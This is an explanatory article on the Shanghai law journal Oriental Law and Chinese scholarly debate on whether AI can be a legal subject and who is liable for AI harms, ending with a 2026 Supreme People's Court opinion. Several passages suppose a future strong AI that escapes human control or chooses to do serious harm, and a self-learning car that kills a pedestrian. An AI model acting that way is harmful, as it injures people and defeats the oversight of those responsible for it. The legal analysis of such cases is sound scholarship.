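# Oriental Law (Dongfang Faxue, 东方法学): A Shanghai Law Journal and China's Debates on AI Law

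## What is Oriental Law, and why does it publish so much on AI?

*Oriental Law* (Dongfang Faxue, 东方法学; ISSN 1674-4039) is a Chinese-language law journal run by the Shanghai Law Society. It publishes at least six issues a year and covers many branches of law. Since 2017 it has published a good deal on artificial intelligence. Jurists have debated in its pages whether an AI can hold rights and owe duties, who should pay when an AI injures somebody, and how the state should regulate systems that generate text and images. Many contributors respond to one another, and at least one has dismissed much of the discussion as an academic bubble.

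A law society in China is an association of legal scholars, judges, prosecutors, lawyers and officials that works under the leadership of the Communist Party, unlike the Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors. It does not license or discipline lawyers. The China Law Society is the national body, and provinces and big cities have their own societies. These societies ordinarily run journals. Besides *Oriental Law*, the Shanghai society publishes a series of collected papers, *Shanghai Law Research* (上海法学研究), which has recently included translations of foreign work on digital law (数字法学), the Chinese academic field covering law on data, algorithms, platforms and AI.

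### How Chinese law journals choose their articles

The fullest account of the editors' side is *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* (Sun Jianwei, 2026), an article on how law journals have responded to digital law. Sun is director of *Oriental Law*'s editorial office and its deputy editor-in-chief, and so is well placed to give this account but hardly neutral on whether the journals have done well.

Chinese universities judge their staff's publications partly by whether they appeared in journals on the Chinese Social Sciences Citation Index (CSSCI). Scholars therefore need to publish in those journals, and the journals need citations to keep their standing. According to Sun, editors often care more about whether a topic is popular enough to bring in citations than about whether the article adds to knowledge. Authors have their own reason to choose such topics, since a policy paper on a new technology takes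 far less preparation than a study of legal foundations.

Some journals also commission sets of articles when a new statute, a new technology or a much-discussed case appears. Sun compares this to a teacher setting the title of a school essay. *Oriental Law* did this for its third issue of 2024, on humanoid robots, and invited young scholars who had not yet published in the journal. Perhaps more often, commissions go to people the editors already trust. A scholar who has worked on digital law for years gets more invitations, publishes more and becomes known for the subject. Newcomers do get published, according to Sun because familiarity with the technology matters more in this field than having studied under the right professor.

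Government policy is another reason. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's central government, have named digital law as an emerging discipline that universities should develop faster. Sun observes that digital law papers have followed new technologies and government priorities almost step by step. Sun also credits some journals with a sharp sense of national strategy and counts service to that strategy among the journals' achievements. Such service is close to a duty for a journal whose publisher works under Party leadership.

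### The State Council's plan of 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council published its development plan for a new generation of AI. In the line that mattered most to jurists, the government called for work to "make clear the legal subject of AI" and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. Guo Shaofei (2018) quotes this line in *“电子人”法律主体论*, an article in *Oriental Law* on AI as an "electronic person".

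A legal subject (法律主体) is any person or thing that the law treats as able to hold rights and owe duties, such as a human being or a company, and legal personality (法律人格) is the status of being one. A car has no legal personality, so it cannot own a garage or be sued. The State Council's wording leaves open whether jurists should consider making the AI itself a legal subject or only settle which people and companies answer for it. Guo took it as support for the first reading. Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, a survey of AI's challenges to civil law, quoted a different passage of the same plan, which warns that AI may disrupt employment, law and social ethics, invade privacy and strain the norms of international relations. Wang wanted no new legal subject for the time being. Both could cite the plan in support because it set tasks and was not a statute, and it gave no machine any rights.

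The plan did show researchers what the government cared about. In *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, the Japanese translation of a study of criminal responsibility in the age of AI, Shanghai criminal law professor Liu Xianquan writes that the plan raised AI development to a national strategy. Liu adds that in October 2018 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that faster AI development was a strategic question for the country.

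Other events also drew legal scholars to AI. Guo recalls the public excitement in 2016 when AlphaGo beat the world's leading Go players. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia declared a robot, Sophia, to be a citizen, which Wang thinks led more jurists to consider the legal status of machines. Chinese legislators were also drafting a civil code, so professors could propose rules on AI and property or injury, and Wang urged the drafters to provide for AI. Universities were setting up AI law schools too. *我国司法人工智能建设的问题与应对* (2018), an article on building AI for China's courts and prosecutors, records new ones at Southwest University of Political Science and Law in December 2017 and at Peking University a month later.

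### Issue 3 of 2018

*Oriental Law* had already printed an article by Yuan Zeng, in its fifth issue of 2017, proposing that an AI should count as a legal subject for some purposes only, with humans still answering behind it. The third issue of 2018 shows how quickly the theme then grew. It carried at least seven articles on AI:

- Wang's survey of civil law, which runs from privacy and the ownership of data to accidents with driverless cars.
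- *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (2018), an analysis of whether intelligent robots can have legal personality.
- An essay in legal philosophy on whether software that learns from large stores of legal data could do a judge's work.
- A study of criminal negligence by Chu Chencheng (2018), in *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向*. Its subject is the responsibility gap (归责间隙), the situation in which an AI causes harm that no human could foresee, so that no one is at fault under ordinary rules.
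- Guo's case for the electronic person (电子人), a new kind of legal subject for autonomous AI systems, beside humans and companies.
- The article on AI in courts and prosecutors' offices.
- A study of copyright in works that robots make, by Shi Guanbin (2018), in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护*.

Five of the seven papers appear in the first forty-odd pages, which suggests that an editor planned at least part of the issue around AI, though it does not prove that the journal commissioned them. Wang, Guo, Chu and Shi worked at universities in Beijing, Henan, Anhui and Hainan, so the journal was not publishing only Shanghai scholars.

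The issue's common theme is who or what counts as a legal subject. At least five of the articles discuss this, even the ones on copyright and the courts. *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* argues that the law deals with subjects, the relations between them and their liability, and that neither the relations nor the liability can be worked out until it is clear who the subjects are. If robots became legal subjects, the law would have to govern relations between humans and robots, and between one robot and another, as well as those between humans. The article also discusses the question in international law, where it bears on nationality and the status of robot weapons in war.

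Four of the seven also discuss or cite Yuan's article from the previous year. Some of these citations are ordinary scholarship, since Yuan had taken a position that others needed to answer. An editor who watches citations would also hope to see them, and the citations alone are not enough to tell scholarly reasons from editorial ones.

### Strong and weak AI

Most of these authors divide AI into strong and weak (强人工智能, 弱人工智能). Guo traces the terms to the American philosopher John Searle, who used weak AI to mean a research tool and strong AI to mean a suitably programmed computer that was the equal of a human mind. The Chinese legal literature instead distinguishes the two by whether the AI has a will of its own. A strong AI does and can act outside its programming, while a weak AI remains a tool within it. The article on the courts uses this division to set out one approach to liability,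 in which humans, such as the designer or the user, answer for a weak AI and a strong AI might answer for itself.

By this definition, a machine that drafted contracts better than every lawyer in Shanghai could still be weak AI, because the definition does not depend on skill. Liu Xianquan places ordinary robots in the past, weak AI in the present and strong AI in the future. Much of the argument in *Oriental Law* was therefore about AI that did not yet exist. Guo draws the line less sharply, holding that even weak AI has some judgment of its own and does not act wholly under human direction. On this view, the law could recognise electronic persons much sooner.

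### How large the field became

Sun has tried to measure the growth of digital law across Chinese law journals. In March 2025, Sun searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic papers, for law papers in CSSCI journals that matched a list of 13 subject words.

| Year | Digital law papers | All law papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 787 | 8,875 | 8.9% |
| 2017 | 912 | 8,926 | 10.2% |
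| 2018 | 1,063 | 7,920 | 13.4% |
| 2019 | 1,356 | 8,378 | 16.2% |
| 2020 | 1,429 | 8,453 | 16.9% |
| 2021 | 1,605 | 8,468 | 19.0% |
| 2022 | 1,924 | 8,526 | 22.6% |
| 2023 | 1,975 | 8,511 | 23.2% |
| 2024 | 1,935 | 8,285 | 23.4% |

The number of digital law papers grew almost two and a half times in eight years, while the total number of papers fell slightly. According to Sun, the field now has more papers in these journals than nearly every established branch of law.

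These figures cover more than AI. Six of the subject words are close to it: artificial intelligence, large model, algorithm, robot, autonomous driving and deepfake. The others are digital law, network, big data, platform liability, blockchain, metaverse and personal information. "Network" (网络) also means the internet, so a paper on online fraud that has nothing to do with AI may count. The list also uses the vocabulary of 2025. Hardly any jurist was writing about the metaverse or large models in 2016, and the list could miss a paper from that year about a slogan since forgotten, which would make the rise look steeper than it was.

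The timing is another reason not to credit the State Council with all of the growth. The number of digital law papers had already risen by 125 in 2017, when the plan was only months old and few papers could have responded to it. The biggest jump, of 319, came in 2022. China's Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, seems a likelier cause than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released near the end of 2022. In 2024 the number of digital law papers fell by 40, but their share of all law papers rose slightly because the total fell faster.

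Sun gives no separate count for *Oriental Law*, so the table cannot show how the journal compares with the others. But the journal kept publishing on AI. Sun's notes cite its articles on the legal order of an "intelligent society" (2020), the governance of general-purpose AI (2023) and copyright in the training of generative AI (2024).

### A protest in the journal's own pages

The sharpest attack on the boom also appeared in *Oriental Law*. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a critique of what Liu calls the anti-intellectual turn in research on AI and law, Liu Yanhong (2019) complained that scholars were attaching "AI" to legal topics at will and inventing false problems. Liu argued from legal dogmatics (法教义学), which solves legal problems with existing rules and concepts rather than by proposing new policy. If a robot hurts someone, a lawyer using this method starts with the law on defective products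 and negligence, and asks for a new rule only if those fail. Liu held that AI had not changed the foundations of law and that the only difficulty was how to apply familiar knowledge in new settings.

Even this protest was tied to the system it criticized. A note on its first page lists it as an interim result of several funded projects, including a major national grant for research on big data and the courts.

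Seven years later Sun quoted Liu's warning that law is not science fiction and agreed that the field needed to hear it. But Sun did not want editors to reject speculative work. Sun argued that technologies can change almost overnight, and that exploring a legal problem early and getting it wrong does less harm than ignoring it, because open debate will eventually separate the real problems from the false ones. Sun also asked editors to keep some pages for the older branches of law, so that not everything in a law journal becomes digital law.

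## Can an AI be a legal subject?

Chinese law does not treat any AI as a legal subject. The Civil Code, in force since 2021, recognises natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations, but has no category for machines. Between 2017 and 2019, contributors to *Oriental Law* argued over whether the law should have one. Some wanted it soon, some wanted it only for machines that did not yet exist, and some opposed it altogether.

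### Limited legal personality

Yuan Zeng opened the argument in the fifth issue of 2017. According to Sun Zhanli's 2018 analysis of robots' legal personality, Yuan reasons that an AI should have legal personality because it can act independently and is therefore fit to hold rights and owe duties. But Yuan would limit that personality, because an AI can answer for the consequences of its acts only to a limited extent. Special liability rules, compulsory insurance and human-centred supervision would make up for this limited accountability.

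The first step is doubtful, because a horse also acts independently and nobody concludes that it should own property. Yuan later relied less on what AI can do. In *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* (2020), which revisits the question in a Shanghai University journal, Yuan argued that the law grants personality to solve practical problems, as it did with companies. On that view, nobody has to prove that an AI has a mind. *Beyond Personhood* traces legal personality from Roman law to trusts and environmental entities and interprets that history in the same way.

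The 2020 article also proposed "piercing the veil" of the AI, a phrase from company law. A company's creditors ordinarily cannot make its shareholders pay its debts, but in exceptional cases a court will hold the shareholders liable. Yuan makes this exception the first rule of liability for AI, so that a victim can claim directly from the humans behind it. This protects the victim but gives the AI's legal personality very little practical effect. Zheng Ge, one of the sceptics in Sun Zhanli's survey, had already objected that personality for the AI is superfluous because humans pay in the end under any of these theories.

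### The electronic person

By an electronic person Guo Shaofei means a device or system, built with electronic technology, that has features of human intelligence and some autonomy. A cash machine does not qualify, because it only follows steps that people have set for it. Besides the Saudi citizenship of the robot Sophia, Guo offers three precedents:

- In November 2010 Paro, a Japanese companion robot in the shape of a baby seal, received an entry in a household register, with its inventor as its father.
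- In February 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that the system driving its cars could count as the "driver" under federal law.
- In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering the status of electronic person for the most sophisticated robots.

Guo admits that such cases are few and that some are only proposals, but they prove even less than this suggests. Google had asked how vehicle safety standards applied to its cars, and being a "driver" under those standards does not give a car the right to own anything. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, quotes the European Parliament's call to consider "all possible legal solutions". A special status for robots was one of those options, intended for the long run.

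Guo's second argument is that the law has changed which humans it counts as legal subjects, and has at times included animals and lifeless things, so there should be room for AI. Zhang Yujie had written in the journal's last issue of 2017 that a difference of species no longer bars anyone from holding rights. *被害者視角* (2021), a Hong Kong paper on whether criminal law should protect AI as a victim, quotes Zhang with approval and adds the case of the palila, a Hawaiian bird. In 1979 an American federal judge gave Hawaii two years to stop grazing on Mauna Kea to protect the bird. But these examples show only that a legislature or court can recognize new legal subjects, not that it has a reason to recognize AI as one.

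That reason has to come from Guo's third argument, that AI meets the tests of substance, capacity and morality that existing legal subjects meet. Guo regards differences of shape and material between humans and AI as inessential and judges the rest by behaviour. A driverless car that waits at red lights and steers round pedestrians shows judgement much as a human driver does, and how the car produces that judgement matters little. Guo concedes that the self-awareness and reason of current systems are still weak, but thinks they are enough to begin with.

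The proposal also has a practical side. Suppose a care robot notices that supplies are running low and orders good but expensive ones, and the patient thinks the price is too high. If the law treats the robot as a thing, the patient bears the whole cost and learns to distrust it. Recognizing the robot as an electronic person means the law can treat it as the patient's agent and apply the ordinary rules of agency. But the robot can pay the shop only if a human provides the money.

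### A status that changes with the technology

Sun Zhanli argues that the answer should depend on how advanced the AI is. For early AI, Sun keeps the "tool theory", under which a court is responsible for the act when its software opens a case or drafts a document. Once humans no longer fully control a system, Sun applies the "control theory". Sun's example is Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot that posted poems online under 27 pen names without readers noticing that the poet was a machine, before a book of its poems appeared in May 2017. The law might give such a robot particular rights, such as copyright, which would in practice put its poems in the public domain. The law would have to treat robots as persons, through a legal fiction like the one it uses for companies, only if strong AI arrives.

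This is more cautious than Guo's proposal because it changes existing law as little as possible at each stage. Sun also says that the case for robot personality rests on human convenience, not on robots' own interests. It is hard to tell, however, when one stage has ended. Sun reads existing law as requiring a consciousness of one's own and the ability to express one's will, but doubts that human consciousness is the right measure for a machine. Sun suggests looking at how humanlike the machine is, which would favour a robot with a face over a more capable program without one.

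Sun's evidence that the matter was urgent is uneven. It includes a story that a chess computer electrocuted a Soviet champion in 1989 after losing to him. Sun gives no source for the story, which is almost certainly a tabloid invention.

### Feng Jie's two conditions

Feng Jie's 2019 study in legal theory, *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, is the journal's most systematic denial that an AI can be a legal subject. Feng first rules out any halfway status. A company is a legal subject even though it cannot go to prison and has fewer rights than a human. How many rights something has is a separate question from whether it can have any, so the limited personality Yuan proposes needs the same justification as full personality.

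Feng borrows from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen the idea that a "person" in law is shorthand for a bundle of rights and duties. To hold them, an entity must meet a factual condition and a normative one. The factual condition is a capacity of will, meaning that the entity knows its rights and can choose whether to use them, and knows its duties and can adjust its conduct to them. The normative condition is that the law grants it the qualification to hold rights and duties, which is a matter of policy. The law of their time denied slaves this qualification even though they had the capacity.

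A company's will comes from the humans designated in its charter to act for it, and the law attributes to the company what they do in that role. Its rights and debts ultimately belong to its members. The law still has good reason to treat it as a legal subject, because keeping its assets separate from its members' protects both investors and creditors.

Chimpanzees are the opposite case. They act for themselves, recognise themselves in mirrors and comfort one another. But according to Feng, a chimpanzee that stops stealing bananas after a beating has learned only that stealing leads to a beating, not that it ought not to steal. In 2015 a New York court refused a writ against unlawful detention for two chimpanzees, reasoning that animals cannot bear legal duties. Feng adds that personality for animals would let people escape their own obligations. For example, the owner of a dog that bites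 a passer-by could set aside a small sum as the dog's property and tell the victim to claim against that.

Feng groups the robot with the chimpanzee. The robot acts on its own "will", and no human serves as its officer. It can learn that one act leads to permission and another to punishment, but it distinguishes a right from a duty only as different code. It also has no property when it is made, so any fund or insurance that pays for its accidents is human money. Feng therefore concludes that the robot fails both conditions.

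Newborn babies are a problem for the factual condition. They don't understand duties, but Chinese law counts them as legal subjects from birth and their parents act for them. If a parent can supply the will a baby lacks, then lacking a will is not enough to exclude an AI. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, a later article in another journal, uses this reasoning to propose treating generative AI as a person of limited capacity under a guardian. Feng could still appeal to the normative condition and argue that the law exists for the benefit of humans, which includes babies but not AI.

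### Does the comparison with companies hold?

A company is a legal subject without a body or a brain, which is enough to refute the claim that AI personality is impossible in principle. But every act of a company is the act of some human, so Feng rightly argues that the example of companies does not show that a machine's own decisions can count as the acts of a legal subject. This objection is strongest where supporters stress that AI acts without humans, because the more autonomous a machine is, the less it resembles a company.

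A legislature could follow the model of the company more closely by giving each AI some capital and human officers. Feng answers that the fund would then be the legal person, which existing law can already create, and the AI would be something the fund owns or uses. The comparison with companies therefore works best where the law does not need to recognise the AI.

### Could a court convict an AI?

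Liu Xianquan raised the question of AI's criminal responsibility in the journal's first issue of 2018 and developed it in the study later translated into Japanese. Liu argues that developers and users are responsible for the crimes of a weak AI, but that a strong AI that decides on its own to do serious harm should itself be held criminally responsible.

Criminal responsibility in Chinese law requires the ability to recognise what one is doing and the ability to control it. Liu Xianquan expects a strong AI to have both, since it could perceive through sensors, judge its acts by the ethical and legal rules in its program, and decide whether to go ahead. It would also be more like a human than a company is, because a company depends on its members for its will. China's 1979 Criminal Law did not include corporate crime, but the 1997 version did, and Liu argues that legislators could add robots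 in the same way.

The reply to the objection that nobody can imprison a program is that lawmakers first decide what is a crime and then find a punishment to fit. A court could delete an AI's data, which Liu Xianquan likens to cutting off a murderer's hands. It could also alter the program so that humans regain control, or erase it entirely as a death sentence. For a robot, the court could restrict its freedom of movement while engineers re-educated it.

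Liu Xianquan draws on the films *A.I.* and *I, Robot* to picture such an AI. The case for acting early is that if strong AI never comes, jurists will have worried for nothing, but if it comes before the law is ready, humans may no longer be able to impose any law on it.

In *知的エージェントをめぐる刑事上のリスク及びその責任帰属* (2020), a paper for a Chinese-Japanese symposium published by Waseda University in Tokyo, Liu Renwen rejects the analogy between companies and robots on three grounds. First, civil and economic law recognised companies before criminal law did, and no such law recognises AI. Second, humans form a company's will. Third, a company keeps the proceeds of its crimes, while an AI can own nothing. The third ground would no longer apply if legislators gave AI property, as Liu Xianquan thinks they might, but the other two still would.

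### The charge of anti-intellectualism

In 2019 Liu Yanhong attacked this whole line of work, including its use of the death of a 22-year-old worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany in June 2015. The press had reported the death as a killing by a robot, and Feng had cited it in the opening paragraph of the article against robot personality. Liu Yanhong argued that the machine could not think at all and that something had set off its automatic routine, as might happen in any industrial accident. On this reasoning, a scholar who calls the death an AI problem should say the same of accidents with tractors.

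Cash machines were a more embarrassing example. China had used them since 1987, but articles in leading law journals now discussed withdrawals with stolen bank cards as property crime in the age of AI. This criticism only partly applies to Liu Xianquan, who calls a cash machine an "ordinary robot" and does not count it as AI because it cannot learn. In his view, using another person's card deceives the machine and is fraud, whereas Xu Ting, who in 2006 took over 170,000 yuan from a faulty machine when his account held about 170 yuan, exploited a breakdown and so committed theft. As Liu Yanhong points out, lawyers had already been debating such cases without reference to AI.

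Sophia, the robot granted citizenship by Saudi Arabia, is the weakest example. Some jurists had argued that any theory of legal personality must account for its citizenship, and a magazine had asked whether dismantling it would be murder. Liu Yanhong considers the citizenship a publicity stunt by a state that had not let women drive, and finds the robot's novelty mainly in its body and face. This argument rules out Sophia as a precedent for Guo and Liu Xianquan, who both cite it.

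The legal objections are more fundamental. A legal subject must be able to hold both rights and duties. Liu Yanhong asks whether an AI that owned the copyright in its work could sue its developer for taking it, whether the developer would need the AI's consent to edit its code, and whether anyone could still own the AI. As for duties, every scheme for making an AI pay uses a human's insurance or fund.

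Punishment must also hurt in order to condemn or deter. Repair shops delete data and replace programs every day, and they care only whether the device works afterwards. Liu Yanhong writes that an AI feels less than an ant does. Liu also doubts that a machine smarter than humans would obey a code that today's jurists had written for it, and asks whether they should legislate for aliens and Iron Man too.

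Liu Renwen replied that this went from one extreme to the other. AI had already done harm: a Tesla on its automatic system crashed fatally in 2016, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and criminals in China had used AI to break the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Liu Renwen also listed the Volkswagen death, but did not answer the point that the machine was not intelligent. Liu Renwen argued that scholars should help legislators write new rules where existing doctrine cannot deal with such risks.

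The two agree on more than their tone suggests. Liu Renwen also denies that an AI can be criminally responsible, and asks why engineers who can make a dangerous program safe by rewriting it did not write it that way in the first place. The proposed alternative is a safety measure. When an AI has seriously harmed people and evidence shows that it will continue to do so, a court or prosecutor could take expert advice and order the danger removed, with no finding of guilt. This would achieve most of what Liu Xianquan's punishments do without requiring the AI to be a legal subject.

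Sun Jianwei's 2026 defence of exploratory work is also narrower than it first appears, since it covers only research that looks moderately ahead from existing technology. Sun concedes that some jurists get their understanding of the technology from science fiction. By that standard, the articles on self-driving cars and chatbots were worth publishing, but a penal code for robots like those in films is harder to defend.

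### What has changed since 2019

Recent AI systems have weakened several claims about what machines cannot do. Liu Yanhong listed five marks of real intelligence: communication, knowledge of oneself, knowledge of the world, the pursuit of goals, and creativity. Current AI agents hold conversations and work towards a goal through long tasks, and only self-knowledge remains seriously in dispute. Feng thought that a machine could match a new case to old ones but could not understand why courts should decide like cases alike. Today's chatbots can explain and apply that principle. Feng could reply that explaining is not understanding, but then the factual condition would depend on a philosophical view about minds rather than on anything a judge could observe.

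The debate is harder to follow because scholars define "strong" and "weak" AI differently. Feng counts systems that learn their own rules from data as strong AI, while Liu Xianquan counts them as weak until they have a will of their own, so the same chatbot can be classified differently from one article to another.

Other arguments do not depend on the technology. Even with better models, an owner could avoid liability by shifting it to a robot with a small fund, and insurance can compensate victims without a new legal subject. The argument from pain depends partly on the technology, because it would fail if an AI could suffer, but greater skill at its tasks does not show that an AI can suffer.

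Generative AI has revived the dispute in other Chinese journals. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* defends treating AI as a fictional legal subject within limits, with a human supervisor and rules for creating and ending that status. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, reply that such trade-offs overlook what a legal subject is, and argue that only humans should have the status.

*Oriental Law* itself returned to the question in discussing copyright and humanoid robots, rather than AI agents. Sun Jianwei lists legal subjects as one of the four themes of the journal's 2024 humanoid robot issue. In *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归*, Ding Wenjie (2023) wrote that the mainstream view in copyright treats AI as a mere tool. Ding proposes asking instead whether the human or the AI contributed most of a work's original expression. If the AI did, and existing incentives are enough to sustain the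 production of such works, the law need not give the AI's owner, designer or user any extra reward. A court could apply that test without deciding whether the AI is a legal subject.

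## Who is liable when an AI causes harm?

Courts have to decide who pays for an accident even if jurists never agree on AI's legal status. Chinese civil law ordinarily applies fault liability, under which people pay for harm they caused deliberately or carelessly. Criminal law punishes carelessness only if the person foresaw the harm or should have. AI that learns by itself is hard to fit under either rule because its makers may be unable to predict what it will do.

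### The responsibility gap

In a 2018 article on criminal law, Chu Chencheng thinks existing law, read broadly if necessary, is enough as long as people use AI as a tool. This holds even for a machine that acts on its own, if somebody means to do harm with it. A court can convict that person under the doctrine of indirect perpetration, which lawyers developed for criminals who use other people as their instruments.

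Negligence is harder, as Chu shows with a case borrowed from the German criminal lawyer Jan Joerden. A driver is following the Rhine in thick fog when the navigation device gives an instruction to turn right, at a point where cars can cross only by boat. The driver turns without braking, the car goes into the river, and the driver and a passenger drown. If the device is ordinary electronics, prosecutors can look to the manufacturer, who could have foreseen that such an instruction might be deadly in fog and could have programmed the device to make drivers stop before the water. But if the device has kept learning since it left the factory and reached its decision by itself, the manufacturer no longer controls it and perhaps could not have foreseen the mistake, which opens the responsibility gap.

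Chu also writes that the difficulty arises as AI nears the "singularity" and escapes human control. In the Rhine case, however, a device that revises its own routes is enough to cause it, so the gap is a more practical problem than Chu's introduction suggests.

### Blame the robot or widen negligence?

German scholars disagree about the remedy. Eric Hilgendorf would adapt the concepts of criminal law to robots, an approach Chu calls "robot criminal law". Joerden and Susanne Beck would keep criminal law for humans and reinterpret the existing rules.

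Hilgendorf argues that definitions are more or less suited to their purpose rather than true or false, and that lawyers have already stretched "responsibility" to cover companies. Criminal law understands an act as conduct controlled by a will. A robot's program determines what it does in each situation, and humans also choose largely by following rules, so Hilgendorf argues that lawyers could call the program the robot's will. A robot has no money to pay damages, but the law could require users to buy insurance or deposit money in a bank account for each robot.

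Guilt is the most difficult step. In 1952 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that blame presupposes a person who is free to choose between right and wrong. Hilgendorf replies that brain research has cast doubt on this freedom in humans, so the law may be relying on a fiction, which it could in principle extend to robots. But a legal fiction needs a practical use, and he does not yet see one here. Engineers can usually change a robot's behavior by reprogramming it. If reprogramming does not work on a self-learning system, society will need some other protection, but that need not be punishment. So even the leading advocate of robot criminal law gives no reason to put a robot on trial today. The useful parts of the theory are the insurance and the deposit, and neither depends on criminal law.

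Chu accepts that robot criminal law might stop fear of prosecution from stifling new technology, but notes the doubts about free will and about what could justify punishing a machine. Reinterpreting the existing rules would keep criminal law recognisable, but in Chu's view it would make too many people criminally negligent. Anyone who sells a self-learning machine knows that it may do something unexpected. If courts treat that general knowledge as foresight of a particular death, developers become suspects whenever their machines kill someone.

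Chu therefore wants to narrow criminal negligence and keep criminal law as a last resort, so that the technology can develop. The drawback is that nobody would go to prison for some deaths. The approach is defensible if another branch of law compensates the families and regulators give developers other reasons to be careful. The concern persisted in 2026, when Sun Jianwei quoted Hilgendorf's warning that machine decisions shift, dissolve or even scatter responsibility, but also listed the restraint of criminal law among the principles that digital technology has not changed.

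### Wang Liming on compensation

In the same issue, Wang Liming, a law professor at Renmin University of China, argued that because robots cannot yet hold rights or duties, their creators or managers should pay compensation under the Product Quality Law and the Tort Liability Law. The Civil Code has since replaced the Tort Liability Law.

Later in the article, Wang is less sure that this is simple. A robot runs on its own algorithm, so Wang thinks the inventor of the program should be responsible for it, rather than simply the producer of the machine. But several people or firms may have written the program together, and they may be hard to identify. Wang's example is Xiaopang, a robot that reportedly smashed the glass of a stand at a Shenzhen trade fair in November 2016 without any command and injured one person.

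This refinement could leave the victim worse off. Someone cut by flying glass can find out who made the robot but can hardly trace a faulty line of code. Product liability avoids this problem by letting the victim claim from the maker, who can then try to recover the money from whoever supplied the software.

If a driverless car has a technical failure, Wang would let the victim claim from the driver under tort and traffic law. If the driving program is at fault, Wang thinks it may be unfair to put the whole cost on the driver, but does not say how to divide it. The courts had given little guidance. Uber had settled with the family of the pedestrian its test car killed in Arizona, so there was no judgment to learn from. Wang proposes a new compulsory liability insurance for driverless cars, so that victims would receive money while lawyers worked out who was liable.

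### An invented accident

In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car keeps learning from its trips after its owner buys it. One wet evening it mistakes a pedestrian with a silver umbrella for a reflection and kills her on a crossing. The maker had tested the car carefully and could not have foreseen the mistake. The owner was sitting in the back and had no duty to watch the road.

| Approach | Who pays the family? | Who faces punishment? |
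|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Neither the maker nor the owner, because neither was careless | Nobody, and Chu would accept this |
| Product liability | The maker, if the car was defective, even without fault | Nobody, on these facts |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy | Nobody |
| Limited legal personality | The AI in name, but its insurance or the humans behind it in practice | No human; Liu Xianquan would punish a strong AI, but only for harm it chose to do |

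Chinese law is less harsh on injured pedestrians in practice than fault liability suggests, because traffic law already departs from the fault rule to protect them. The ordinary compulsory motor insurance pays first, and the vehicle's side normally pays the rest if the pedestrian did nothing wrong.

A product liability claim depends on what counts as a defect. The family would argue that a car that cannot recognise a pedestrian on a crossing is unreasonably dangerous, regardless of what its maker knew. The maker would answer that the car was sound when it left the factory and changed afterwards. The Product Quality Law in force when Wang wrote also excused a maker if no one could have detected the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If courts applied that excuse generously to self-learning machines, the responsibility gap would reappear under product liability, which ought to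 close it.

Insurance is the surest way to pay the family. But it gives the maker little reason to build a safer car unless dangerous models cost more to insure or the insurer can recover its money from the maker.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion of 2026

China still has no general AI statute. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI (关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见), whose 24 articles guide lower courts in applying existing laws. Article 3 applies fault liability unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. To judge fault, courts consider how autonomous and transparent the AI is and how much harm it could do. They also consider what its developer or provider did to prevent harm, what more was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result.

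This is close to Wang's position, because the court works with existing law and looks to humans and companies for payment. But the similarity does not show that the court took the idea from *Oriental Law*. The court's newspaper published an account of the drafting, Jiang Peishan's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). It reports that the drafters started work in 2025, studied judges' questions, earlier cases and foreign law, and consulted local courts, industry, scholars and government departments. They also held that the Civil Code required different liability rules for different uses of AI.

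In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for intelligent rule of law, welcomed the fault rule because developers who are not at fault will not have to pay, which protects their enthusiasm for innovation. This exemption also produces the responsibility gap, which the court narrows by treating physical products differently. Sun Haoliang (2026), vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* that self-driving cars and other AI in physical form fall under product liability because they act directly on people and property.

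Courts decide whether such a product is defective by considering its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user has over it. In the invented accident, the capacity to learn could decide the case for either side. A court might hold that a company selling a self-learning car takes on the risk of what the car learns. Or it might doubt that the car was defective when sold, because the car kept learning afterward.

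### Assisted driving and the evidence

Most of the cases now reaching the courts concern cars that only assist a human driver. Liu Xi (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！*, a newspaper report on the new rules, describes a common complaint that the system switches itself off a second before the collision, handing control and blame back to the driver. The court lets a victim claim from both the driver and the car's maker or seller if a defect and the driver's own mistake combined to cause the harm. Shen says each pays in proportion to its responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares. Since each owes only its own share, the victim may not be fully compensated if the driver has no money.

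Drivers cannot use driving assistance as an excuse for their own offences. In a dangerous driving case it published as guidance in February 2026, the court held that a person who switches on driving assistance is still the driver. Jiang reports that under Article 20 of the opinion, a driver who installs a device to fool the car's attention monitoring and then causes an accident can face prosecution. Consumers can also sue sellers who mislead them about a car's level of automation, for instance by advertising assisted driving as self-driving, as CCTV News (2026) reported in *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则*.

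The rules of evidence may matter as much as the rules of liability. Without the car's records, the family in the hypothetical accident could hardly prove that the car mistook their relative for a reflection. Courts can now require makers, sellers and operators to hand over the complete and genuine driving records a case needs. Cheng Zijiao (2026) notes in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that if a party holding evidence refuses without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what the evidence would show. Cheng adds that the rule's value will depend on how firmly courts apply it.

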